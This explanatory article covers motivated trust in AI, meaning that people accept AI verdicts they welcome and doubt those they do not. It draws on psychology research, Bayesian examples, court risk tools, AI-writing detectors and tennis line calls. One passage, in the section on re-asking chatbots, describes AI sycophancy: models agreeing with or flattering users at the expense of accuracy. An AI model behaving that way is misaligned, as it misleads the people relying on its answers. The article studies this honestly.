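# Motivated trust in AI: accepting AI judgments when they are favorable and rejecting them when they are not

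## What is motivated trust in AI?

Motivated trust in AI is the tendency to trust an AI system more when its output is welcome and less when it is unwelcome, beyond what the evidence about its accuracy warrants. It is a form of motivated reasoning, which is psychologists' term for reasoning influenced by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Courts, employers, publishers and sports tours now use automated systems to make decisions, and someone involved usually wants a certain outcome.

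Suppose a regional manager at a construction firm receives forecasts from an AI system that uses site reports to predict whether each building will finish on schedule. The manager's bonus depends on buildings finishing on time. On Monday the system predicts that a clinic will finish on time, and the manager reports this to head office as settled. On Thursday it predicts that a school will finish six weeks late, and the manager replies that the software doesn't understand construction. The manager has visited neither site. Both forecasts come from the same system, with the same kind of data and the same track record, and differ only in whether they favor the manager.

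An output can be favorable to a person by serving their interests, as Monday's forecast served the manager's bonus, or by supporting what they already believe, as when an AI fact-checker sides with a reader's party. The two often coincide, but not always. If the manager had privately expected the school to run late, Thursday's forecast would be bad for the bonus but would support that belief.

Now let the manager handle 200 forecasts, 100 favorable to the bonus and 100 unfavorable, with the two groups equally accurate. The manager accepts 95 of the favorable ones and 60 of the unfavorable ones. Call the difference between the two rates the acceptance gap:

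95/100 − 60/100 = 35 percentage points

If 90 forecasts in each group are correct, the manager has accepted at least 5 wrong favorable forecasts, since only 90 were correct. The manager has also rejected at least 30 correct unfavorable forecasts, since at most 10 of the 40 rejected were wrong. Equal accuracy matters because a careful manager would also reject more forecasts of delays if the system were wrong far more often when predicting them.

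Real cases are usually less clear-cut. In July 2026 a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of having used AI to write part of an old post, citing Pangram, an AI tool that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), deBoer recounts that the tool labeled the disputed passage of about 300 words entirely AI-written, with high confidence. When he entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, the tool labeled it entirely human-written, again with high confidence. He remarked that the self-interested move would be to point to the second result and get indignant. Instead, the contradiction made him less confident in the tool overall, including in the result that cleared him. He also knew who had written the passage, so he had a reason to doubt the first result besides disliking it.

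### Trust and reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may greatly trust a system that agrees with them without assessing its advice, and that people who distrust a system may have to rely on it anyway.

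The second situation appears in Esthappan (2024), *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, which draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large US criminal courts. The judges decide whether to hold or release defendants before trial, with the help of scores that estimate the risk of flight or rearrest. These tools are regression formulas, simpler than most of what is now called AI, but they put the judge in the same position. Judge Brown told Esthappan that when a score is high, he looks for the reasons behind it to see whether he agrees. He also said that when he is in a hurry and hasn't read the file, he goes straight to the score.

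*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found only a loose link between participants' trust in the AI and their tendency to follow its recommendations (r = .425). Differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the advice. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

The acceptance gap measures reliance, because it counts what people accept and reject, while survey questions about how reliable a system seems measure trust. An experiment can easily find an effect on one and not the other.

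Raees and Papangelis also give the standard researchers use to judge reliance. Reliance is appropriate when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. The construction manager over-relies on good news and under-relies on bad. An auditor who pooled all 200 forecasts would miss this pattern. They would see that the manager accepted 77.5% of the forecasts from a system that is right 90% of the time, and would probably conclude that the manager is mildly reluctant to use the software in general.

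### General leanings for or against machines

Distrust of algorithms is called algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the idea to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book described experts' skepticism when told that simple statistical formulas predicted better than they did. Experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015 made the term widely known. Participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and either their own or another participant's. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, they turned away from it even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes. Logg and colleagues note that participants in the control conditions chose the algorithm more often than the human, so the experiments don't show that people distrust algorithms in general, although later authors often cited them as proof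 of this.

Logg and colleagues' own experiments pointed the other way. In one of them, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

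weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143, was advised 163 and then guessed 153 moved halfway toward the advice and scores 50%. On average, participants moved 45% of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who forecast regularly also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) again found a preference for AI advice, but neither AI nor human advisors changed what people did when their behavior carried incentives.

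Automation bias is a tendency to favor machines so strongly that a person follows a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis connect it with a belief that the system is superior.

None of these leanings depends on what the output says. A manager who accepts every forecast or rejects every forecast has an acceptance gap of zero, even if they judge badly. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which draws on interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, describes something close to wholesale rejection. Judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing risk tool, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". The paper attributes this to organizational factors, including local court norms and changes to the tool itself, rather than to the judges' personal distrust.

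Judge Miller, one of Esthappan's interviewees, advises following the risk tool when a judge is going to release a defendant on a promise to return. Miller reasons that the tool draws on a vast amount of data and is more accurate than the judge's gut. In other cases, Miller treats the tool like lane markings that a driver sometimes has to cross. Miller's confidence in the tool depends on where the case is already heading, which fits neither algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation. This isn't clear proof of motivated trust, because defendants headed for easy release tend to face lighter charges, and a mistaken score may do less damage in their cases.

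A person's general attitude toward AI can also conflict with the appeal of a favorable output. In *Pangram Overreach and the Context of Truth-finding*, Reijers (2026) observes that some opponents of AI support Pangram, an AI system, because it helps catch AI writing. General aversion to AI would lead them to distrust Pangram, as other opponents do on the grounds that it is unreliable and biased.

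### Sincere bias and deliberate advocacy

People with motivated trust believe what they say about the system, unlike deliberate advocates, who attack an output they know is sound because doing so serves a client, an employer or a cause.

Defense lawyers are the obvious example, since their role requires them to be one-sided. *Arguing the Algorithm*, an article on pretrial risk assessment, argues that defenders are well placed to challenge the data science behind risk scores and to use the tools' introduction as leverage in plea bargaining. *Risk & Needs Assessments*, the National Legal Aid & Defender Association's guidance for defenders, indicates that the same kind of assessment can also support an argument for diverting a low-risk client. A lawyer who attacks high scores and cites low ones shows a large acceptance gap in public but may have no private bias. Many such challenges are also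 sincere. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in US public defense about their efforts to scrutinize software for facial recognition, gunshot detection and DNA analysis. Jin and Salehi regard the ability to contest such systems as a condition of using them accountably.

One judge in Esthappan's study admitted to using risk scores strategically, while another seems to have sincerely doubted them. Judge Hall said, "sometimes we'll use it as a justification," and gave the example of a victim who wants a defendant locked up when the judge is inclined to set bond. Judge Garcia thought the scores were often wrong. She dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack because it was based on a long criminal history. She also complained in an interview that the tool left out weapons, and months later Esthappan watched her detain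 a low-scoring defendant for that reason in a case involving a high-capacity gun magazine. Her consistency in private and in court suggests that she meant what she said. She objected to both high and low scores and identified a specific omission, so her objections may simply have been correct.

Someone watching from the public gallery would find it hard to tell Hall and Garcia apart. Esthappan reports that judges opened hearings by declaring that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score was politically unhelpful, they habitually began with "despite the" score and then assessed the case morally. A sincere doubter and a strategist can both speak that way and even use the same arguments, because every real system has flaws that anyone can cite, and the strategist has good reason to sound sincere.

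Professional tennis, where cameras and software now make many of the line calls, offers an example. At a tournament in Madrid in April 2025, Alexander Zverev disputed an electronic call and photographed the ball's mark on the clay. Reuters' *Tennis-The camera never lies* (2025) quotes him as alleging "a defect in the system" and putting the error at four or five centimeters, while still calling himself a fan of the technology. Tennis Now reports that the umpire told him to accept the call because the system was the same for both players, though a system that treats players equally can still be wrong. Zverev may have been right, he may have seen the mark he hoped to see, or he may have wanted to put pressure on the umpire, and a spectator could not tell which. Aryna Sabalenka, who had photographed a disputed mark in Stuttgart the same month, disputed a human official's call in Paris some weeks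 later. She then said, according to the WTA, the women's tour, that she trusted the electronic system more than most referees. Her behavior is consistent if she thinks that machines err less often than people do.

An advocate and a sincerely biased person differ in what they privately believe, so telling them apart takes a private method, such as a confidential interview of the kind Hall gave. A secret bet would also work in principle. If both had to stake their own money on whether the disputed output is correct, the advocate would bet that it is and the biased person would bet that it isn't. Better evidence about accuracy might change the biased person's mind, but the advocate already accepts that the output is correct.

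### Whose interests are at stake

What counts as favorable depends on who is looking at the output.

- For people judged by an AI, a favorable output is one that gets them the loan, the job, the release or the clean record.
- For professionals who use an AI in their work, such as judges, doctors and editors, it is one that confirms the judgment they had already formed or gives them cover for a hard decision.
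- Managers benefit from outputs that show targets met or that support a decision they have already made.
- Developers want results that make their system look accurate and safe, and answers that suit the company and its owner.
- Regulators have a stake in findings that bear out the position they have taken, whether they approved a system or moved against it.
- For critics of AI, the welcome outputs are the errors and harms that confirm their warnings.
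- Members of the public mostly have nothing personal to gain from a given output, so for them a favorable one is usually one that agrees with their moral or political views.

The same AI output can be favorable to one person and unfavorable to another. A low risk score benefits the defendant and helps Judge Hall defend a decision to release them, but it is bad news for the victim who wants the defendant held.

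People judged by an AI often know facts that nobody else can check. In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the $13,000 Caine Prize for African Writing with a story that the AI-detection tool Pangram flagged as almost entirely AI-generated. Kundizeza says the story is entirely his own work. Pangram's maker claims that the tool misidentifies AI use in only 1 of 24,000 cases, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), a digest of press commentary. An author would issue the same denial whether or not he had used AI, so outsiders can learn very little from the denial alone. Slate writer Alex Kirshner, quoted in the same digest, runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences in the hope of a favorable verdict.

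Unlike most users, developers can respond to an unwelcome output by changing the system. In June 2025, Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, called one of its answers a "major fail" after it highlighted political violence by the American right, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a 'major fail'*. That August, Grok sided with Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, in a dispute with Musk. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Sides with Altman as ChatGPT Backs Musk in Bizarre AI Showdown*, Musk objected that Grok gave too much credibility to established news media and said his company was working to fix the problem. He also posted a screenshot in which OpenAI's own chatbot, ChatGPT, took his side. The verdicts came from two different systems, so the episode is not strictly an acceptance gap, and Musk's complaint about Grok's sources could have merit.

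## How does wanting an answer change the way people judge its source?

The construction manager's stated reason for rejecting Thursday's forecast was that the software doesn't understand construction. The standard psychological account of motivated reasoning is largely about where such reasons come from. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that a wish affects belief indirectly, by influencing which facts and rules a person calls to mind.

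Kunda separates two kinds of motive. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, and uses the methods that seem most appropriate for finding it. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer, and reasons roughly as follows:

1. They search memory for facts and rules that could support the answer they want, and so retrieve only part of what they know.
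2. They combine what they have found, sometimes into a new theory made up for the occasion.
3. They consider whether the result would persuade a dispassionate observer.
4. If it would, they draw the conclusion they wanted. If it wouldn't, they often have to accept the unwelcome one.

A student who wants to believe they will do well at university may remember more successes than failures and work out why their personality suits academic work. The student doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought up different memories. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrows from two other psychologists.

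Some of the evidence comes from experiments that Kunda ran with Sanitioso and Fong. They led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked them all to recall their own past behavior. Those led to favor introversion recalled introverted behavior faster and extraverted behavior more slowly. But when the researchers selected people who were already clearly extraverted or introverted, the extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait the researchers had praised.

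The construction manager could do the same with the forecasting system's history. On Monday the manager remembers the buildings the system got right, and on Thursday the one it got badly wrong. Both memories may be accurate. But if the manager had just watched the system correctly predict 30 delays in a row, the manager would find Thursday's objection much harder to believe. On Kunda's account, motivated trust should therefore be strongest where a system's record is mixed or little known.

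People who want a particular answer can stay biased even when they also want to be accurate. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, and liked them better than the other two. Kunda interprets this to mean that they wanted an accurate picture of their date and also wanted that person to be nice. A professional who has to work with an AI system every day may likewise study it closely and still rate it too generously.

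Kunda was partly answering critics who had argued in the 1970s that all these experiments had a simpler explanation. People might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem plausible, even if they had no wish to reach them. Her reply relies on studies in which people freely acted against their own attitudes and then changed those attitudes to match what they had done. The change depended on people feeling an uncomfortable arousal that they could not attribute to anything else, which is hard to explain if they were only inferring their attitudes from their behavior.

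### A medical test that never changed color

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the early experiment closest to a test of trust in an AI. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of it. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that they believed tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, then waited to see whether it turned green. The researchers told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, so everyone saw the same result, but it was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

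People who were hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. Ditto and Lopez also found that people with the unwelcome result were more likely to retest themselves, listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the test, and rated the test as less accurate. The groups therefore differed both in how much they trusted the test (the accuracy ratings) and in what they did with the result (the waiting and retesting).

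Participants had the same information about how well the test worked, so the result itself must have changed their opinion of it. Wishful thinking need not fully explain the change, because someone who feels healthy has some reason to find a bad result surprising. The Bayesian reply to these experiments starts from this point.

Another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments measured how much evidence people wanted before making up their minds. Participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with damning information about the student, one at a time, and could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. According to Gilbert, those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept turning them over in search of something good.

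The psychologist Thomas Gilovich describes a double standard in which people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. The first standard is much easier to meet because almost any claim has some supporting evidence.

People who want to reject a claim can be good at testing it. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated reasoning and the Wason selection task*, used a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Suppose each of four cards has a personality type on one side and a lifespan on the other, and the rule to test is "everyone of type A dies early". The visible sides read "type A", "type B", "dies early" and "dies late". The cards to turn over are "type A" and "dies late", because only they can disprove the rule. Many people turn over "dies early", but the rule allows people of type B to die early too. In one of the studies,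 participants whose rule implied their own early death solved the puzzle far more often than participants whose rule posed no threat. Someone scrutinizing an unwelcome AI output may similarly find a real error that they would have missed in a welcome one.

Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, build on Kunda's account with a simple model of how people judge whether a news item is true. A correct judgment is worth 1 to the reader if it suits their views and 1 − v if it doesn't, where v measures how much they care which way the answer goes. A wrong judgment is worth nothing. Let p be the probability, in the reader's own estimation, that the item is true. Calling an unwelcome item true is the better choice when p(1 − v) is greater than 1 − p. The same comparison for a welcome item gives a lower bar:

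accept unwelcome news if p > 1 / (2 − v)

accept welcome news if p > (1 − v) / (2 − v)

A neutral reader has v = 0, and both thresholds are 50%. If v is 0.5, the reader accepts welcome news once it seems 33% likely to be true, but requires 67% for unwelcome news. This reader would accept news that seems 95% likely whether or not it is welcome, but would accept news that seems 60% likely only if it is welcome. The double standard therefore matters most when the evidence is moderate or hard to interpret.

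### Faulting the method, or the whole field

Ditto and Lopez's participants had their health at stake, but those in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979) had only an opinion to protect. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two purported studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other suggesting that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method produced which result, so each supported deterrence for some readers and contradicted it for others. Both groups found the results and procedures that confirmed their own beliefs more convincing, as Lord and colleagues had predicted. The researchers attributed this to people taking agreeable evidence at face value and scrutinizing the rest.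 In 1996, Edwards and Smith called the idea that prior beliefs affect scrutiny "widely accepted".

The experiment is also famous for the claim that supporters and opponents who read the same mixed evidence end up further apart, but this has held up less well. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) reported four studies in which people's ratings of essays on two controversial issues were substantially biased toward their own side. The polarization observed on capital punishment came from people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed, which are weaker evidence than measurements taken before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a follow-up published in 1996, concluded that polarization is "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. Some of what earlier work had counted as polarization was people with no view forming a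 moderate one. It is therefore safer to expect people to rate an AI lower when it disagrees with them than to expect the disagreement to make their views more extreme.

Lord and colleagues' readers could criticize a method because they had a description of it. People often see only a conclusion, but they can still decide that science is unable to answer the question at all. Geoffrey Munro studied this response in work published in 2010. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants read research abstracts that either supported or threatened their existing belief about whether homosexuality is linked to psychopathology. Those whose belief was threatened agreed more strongly that scientific methods cannot settle the question than those whose belief was supported. They also agreed more strongly than a control group, so the difference wasn't just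 due to welcome findings raising people's opinion of science.

The threatened readers also rated science as less able to answer questions the abstracts had not mentioned: whether spanking is effective, how herbal supplements affect health and whether star signs are linked to personality.

"The software doesn't understand construction" is the same kind of argument. The manager can use it to reject the forecast for the school, and any later unwelcome forecast, without finding an error in it. Applied consistently, the argument would also be a reason to reject the welcome forecast for the clinic.

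A claim that AI can't judge a certain kind of case may be correct. Judge Garcia, for example, could point to a specific gap in the risk tool. Such a complaint is suspect when it names no missing information and comes up only after bad news. Munro's results suggest that one unwelcome verdict could also lower a person's opinion of AI in unrelated uses. But Munro asked about science in general, and people may not group AI systems together in the same way.

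### Why AI is easy to believe or doubt at will

If people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, then a source that supplies justifications for both sides allows a lot of motivated trust. The experiments above used paper strips, essays and abstracts, so applying their results to AI is an inference, but AI systems have several features of such a source.

Most users can't see how an AI system arrived at its output. They can suppose that a welcome output reflects patterns too subtle for a person to notice, and object to an unwelcome one because nobody knows how the system reached it. Both claims may be true of the same system. The vast data Judge Miller cites in favor of the risk tool would support every score it produces, including the ones Miller sets aside.

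Vague standards make it easier to judge a source by whether its answer is welcome. Kunda describes research by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, which found that people were more likely to consider themselves above average on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, that each person can define in terms of their own strengths. The tendency weakened when participants had to use a specific definition. "Reliable" is similarly ambiguous when applied to an AI. A forecasting system may be good at identifying which buildings will be finished late but poor at estimating by how many weeks. A manager who has never decided what "reliable" means can judge the system on how well it identifies late buildings when the forecast is favorable, and on how well it estimates the delay when the forecast is unfavorable.

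AI systems also have well-known failures that anyone can cite against any output. Any writer whom Pangram flags, whether or not they used AI, can now cite the contradictory verdicts that deBoer got from it. The objection has some merit, but it applies equally to every writer whom the tool clears. A system's general error record can show how often it is wrong, but not which outputs are wrong. The construction manager could truthfully say that the forecasting system makes mistakes, but that would not justify rejecting four times as many unfavorable forecasts as were wrong.

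Chatbots add something that Ditto and Lopez's participants did not have. However often those participants tested themselves, the strip stayed the same color. A chatbot can give a different answer when a user asks the question again or words it differently. Suppose that a model gives the welcome answer 20% of the time and that each try is independent of the others. The chance of getting at least one welcome answer in five tries is 1 minus the chance of getting none:

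1 − 0.8^5 = 1 − 0.328 = 0.672, or about 67%

Ten tries raise the chance of getting at least one welcome answer to 89%. People who retest only when they dislike the result, as Ditto and Lopez's participants tended to, will therefore end up with a welcome answer most of the time, even from a model that usually gives an unwelcome one.

A user who gets several unwelcome answers from a model before a welcome one has collected good evidence against the welcome one. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the model is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The user gets four unwelcome answers, then a welcome one, and stops. If the welcome answer is true, the probability of that sequence is 0.2^4 × 0.8, or 0.00128. If it is false, the probability is 0.8^4 × 0.2, or 0.08192, which is 64 times as high. Someone who initially thought both answers equally likely and counted all five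 responses would put the chance that the welcome answer is true at about 1.5%. A colleague who saw only the last response, and assumed the user had asked once, would put it at 80%.

Real tries are not fully independent. A model that misinterprets a question will often do so again, which makes similar answers more likely and lowers the chance of getting the hoped-for answer at least once in five tries below 67%. Rewording the question can raise the chance. Many models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, so a user who reveals the hoped-for answer in the question may raise the chance of getting it on each try well above 20%. This also happens with systems other than chatbots, and loan officers have re-run a scoring system in much the same way. Users can do this without intending to, because rewording a question after a bad answer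 feels like clarifying it and sometimes does clarify it.

### Does greater ability reduce the bias?

Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies motivated reasoning, does not think careful, intelligent people are less prone to it. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, he argues that people's goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes fit their evaluation of evidence to the conclusions they hope to see. Studies by Kahan and colleagues reported that people who scored higher on tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection were more prone to motivated reasoning. Kunda's account allows for this, since better reasoners can build better justifications. But the finding is contested, and Cefala and colleagues cite a 2021 replication attempt by Persson and others against it.

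Their own experiment had mixed results. They gave a news quiz to broadly representative samples in Austria, Germany and the UK, with questions on immigration, climate change, inequality and a group of contentious scientific topics. They used survey answers to identify which participants had a leaning on each topic. They also recorded participants' education and gave them a short version of a standard abstract reasoning test. They measured motivated reasoning as the difference between how often people were right when the correct answer suited their views and when it didn't. This measure is close to the acceptance gap, except that it counts correct judgments instead of accepted outputs.

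People with higher test scores or more education were right more often, including when the truth went against them. But across all topics combined, the gap between their accuracy on welcome and unwelcome answers was no smaller. For example, if one group is right 70% of the time on welcome answers and 50% on unwelcome ones, and a more able group is right 80% and 60% of the time, the more able group is better informed but equally biased. Some of the disagreement about intelligence may arise because some studies measure accuracy and others measure bias.

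On the scientific topics, more educated participants did show a larger gap. Cefala and colleagues found that people with more education or higher test scores also held stronger opinions on these topics, and suggest that attitudes to science may be a bigger part of their identity. Motivated reasoning was also considerably stronger than in earlier studies with easier questions. The researchers take this as a sign that complex subjects leave more room for motivated reasoning, as the two thresholds in their model would predict.

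The quiz's second round resembles taking advice from an AI. For each question, participants saw a report about the correct answer that was informative but sometimes wrong, and they could then revise their own answer. Most were reluctant to change their answers, especially when the report contradicted an answer that suited their views. On the scientific topics, this special reluctance grew with test scores. Among people who overestimated their first-round scores, those who overestimated the most learned the least from the reports.

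## When is it reasonable to doubt an AI that gives unwelcome news?

Some of the quiz participants who kept their answers after a report contradicted them may have been reasoning well. Anyone with good grounds for a belief should trust a source less after it contradicts that belief. If a bathroom scale shows that an adult weighs 15 pounds, the adult should conclude that the scale is broken, and this is not wishful thinking. The same reasoning about an AI system can look like motivated trust.

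Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how far trust should fall:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, such as "this AI is reliable", and E is evidence, such as the AI's verdict. P(H), the prior, is the probability a person gives H before seeing E. P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of E.

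Suppose a homeowner makes an insurance claim for water damage, and the insurer's AI system judges whether the claim is valid. The homeowner has read the policy and kept the plumber's report, and is 90% sure that it is. The AI is either reliable, which means right 95% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. The homeowner thinks there is an 80% chance that it is reliable. If 1,000 claimants were in this position and all these probabilities were correct, the AI's verdicts would come out as follows:

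| Situation | AI says "valid" | AI says "invalid" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable AI, valid claim | 684 | 36 |
| Reliable AI, invalid claim | 4 | 76 |
| Coin-toss AI, valid claim | 90 | 90 |
| Coin-toss AI, invalid claim | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 788 | 212 |

Of the 212 claimants who hear "invalid", 112 have a reliable AI, so trust in the AI should fall from 80% to 112/212, or about 53%. The claim is valid in 126 of the 212 cases, so belief in the claim should fall from 90% to about 59%. For claimants who hear "valid", trust should rise to 688/788, or about 87%, and belief in the claim to about 98%.

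This calculation doesn't depend on what the homeowner wants. If an investigator started out 90% sure that the claim was invalid, their trust in the AI would rise to 87% after it answered "invalid". The two would then disagree about the AI, even though they started with the same opinion of it and both reasoned correctly from their beliefs.

Trust also falls much further after the unwelcome verdict (27 points) than it rises after the welcome one (7 points). This isn't a bias either, because the homeowner expects to hear "valid" and so learns little from hearing it. The small rises are common enough to offset the rare large falls, so average trust across all 1,000 claimants stays at 80%.

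Bayes' rule doesn't justify every loss of trust, though. It also requires the homeowner's belief in the claim to fall by 31 points. A homeowner who trusts the AI less but stays 90% sure the claim is valid has used the verdict as evidence about the AI but not about the claim. And a person who thinks the claim equally likely to be valid or invalid has no reason to change their trust, because a reliable AI and a coin toss would each produce "invalid" half the time. The construction manager, who had visited neither site, was probably closer to this position than to the homeowner's.

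Experience with AI often provides little basis for an estimate like the homeowner's 80%. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or did each half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

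The questions were also hard. Students in a preliminary trial got 47% right with two options to choose from, so their own opinions were a poor guide to how good each chatbot was. Without feedback, people can learn much about an AI from whether it agrees with them only if they know a lot about the subject.

### Where bias can still enter

A person can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still end up with motivated trust if wishful thinking inflated the prior. Suppose the plumber's report and the policy wording justify only 60% confidence that the claim is valid. After an "invalid" verdict, a homeowner who started at 60% should have 77% trust in the AI and give the claim a 20% chance of being valid. A homeowner who started at 90% because of wishful thinking ends up with 53% trust in the AI and gives the claim a 59% chance. This homeowner's only mistake was the inflated prior, so an experiment that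 looks only at the reaction to the verdict will miss it.

Bias can also affect how much weight a person gives the output. One tempting error is to count the same doubt twice. The homeowner hears "invalid", lowers their trust in the AI to 53%, and then reasons that its verdict shouldn't count for much. But their 59% confidence in the claim already allows for the possibility that the AI is no better than a coin toss. If they go back to 90% and weigh the verdict again using the reduced trust, they use the verdict as a reason to discount itself, and end up 76% sure of the claim. This mistake is motivated if people make it only when the output is unwelcome, but not if they make it with every surprising output.

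People's choices about what to check are harder to judge, because checking unwelcome outputs more often can be entirely rational. Suppose the claim is worth $8,000 and an independent assessor, who always finds the truth, charges $300. If the AI labels the claim invalid, the homeowner thinks there is a 59% chance that it is wrong, so the check is worth about $4,750 on average. If the AI labels the claim valid, the chance of an error is under 2%. Even a homeowner who cared as much about a wrongful payment as about a wrongful refusal would then value the check at about $140, less than the assessor's fee, and skip it.

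Suppose a claims officer thinks a claim is equally likely to be valid or invalid. Whether the AI recommends payment or refusal, its verdict has a 14% chance of being wrong, and checking it is worth $1,120. If the officer should care equally about both errors, these figures give no reason to check only the refusals or only the payments. People may also check less without deciding to. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research which found that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

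It can also be reasonable to check some AI judgments more carefully than others because some errors do more harm. A doctor may check good news from an AI, such as an all-clear, more carefully than a warning because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary scan. Unequal checking is therefore evidence of motivated trust only if it isn't fully explained by how likely each error is and how much it would harm the people whose interests the checker is supposed to protect.

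Even choosing a like-minded source can make sense. *Audi Alteram Partem*, a working paper on an experiment about selective exposure to information, considers two sources with opposite biases. Each reports the truth when it knows it and otherwise gives the answer it favors. Suppose each source knows the truth half the time and the homeowner can consult only one before deciding whether to pursue the claim. A source biased toward "valid" will say "invalid" only when it knows the claim is invalid, so its bad news is conclusive. Consulting it raises the homeowner's chance of being right from 90% to 95%. Consulting a source biased toward "invalid" doesn't improve that chance, because the claim would still be more likely valid than not after bad news, and good news would only confirm the homeowner's plan. According to the paper, a Bayesian is better off with the like-minded source unless the opposing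 one is sufficiently more reliable.

For the same reason, a user should take a sycophantic chatbot seriously when it says they are wrong, and should give its agreement little weight. This works only if the user changes their mind when the chatbot disagrees.

### Why many experiments can't tell the difference

An experimenter could recruit people like the homeowner, give each a random verdict, and ask how reliable the AI seems. Those who heard "valid" would answer 87% on average, and those who heard "invalid" would answer 53%. Motivated trust would account for none of this 34-point gap, even though the gap would look like strong evidence of it.

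Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two of the most common experimental designs often have this flaw. In one, which they call Outcome Switching, researchers describe the same method to everyone but vary whether it reached a politically welcome conclusion, much as Lord, Ross and Lepper did with the death penalty studies. In the other, Party Cues, researchers give everyone the same information but vary whether a friendly or an opposing political source endorses it.

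Random assignment shows that a motive caused a difference only if the assignment affects people's reasoning solely through the motive, a condition called excludability. Tappin and colleagues object that both designs violate this condition. Switching the conclusion changes whether readers like it, but also whether it fits their other beliefs. Switching the source changes how readers feel about the speaker, but also how competent or honest they have reason to think the speaker is.

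Research on AI uses both designs. Wischnewski and Krämer asked 477 people to read an article, supposedly by an AI or by a human, that argued for or against their side of a polarizing issue. Readers who trust the opposing article less may know of counterarguments. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) varied the politics of chatbots that checked headlines. The chatbots changed people's trust in headlines regardless of the chatbots' politics. A political mismatch between user and chatbot mattered only for headlines far from the user's politics, where ideologically distant chatbots raised trust less than moderate ones did. That could reflect hostility to the other side, or a reasonable suspicion that a partisan chatbot is least dependable on partisan headlines. The same ambiguity applies to Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment on favorable algorithmic decisions and Liu and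 Moore's experiments on AI verdicts that match people's views.

In a 2019 review of research on opinions about climate change, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath concluded that the evidence is equally consistent with people rejecting unwelcome facts and with people wanting the truth but differing over which evidence is credible. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that researchers have recognized the difficulty of telling these apart since at least 1993. They add that even knowing what a person believed before and after a piece of news isn't enough to judge whether the person reasoned well, because how much the belief should change depends on how the person interpreted the news.

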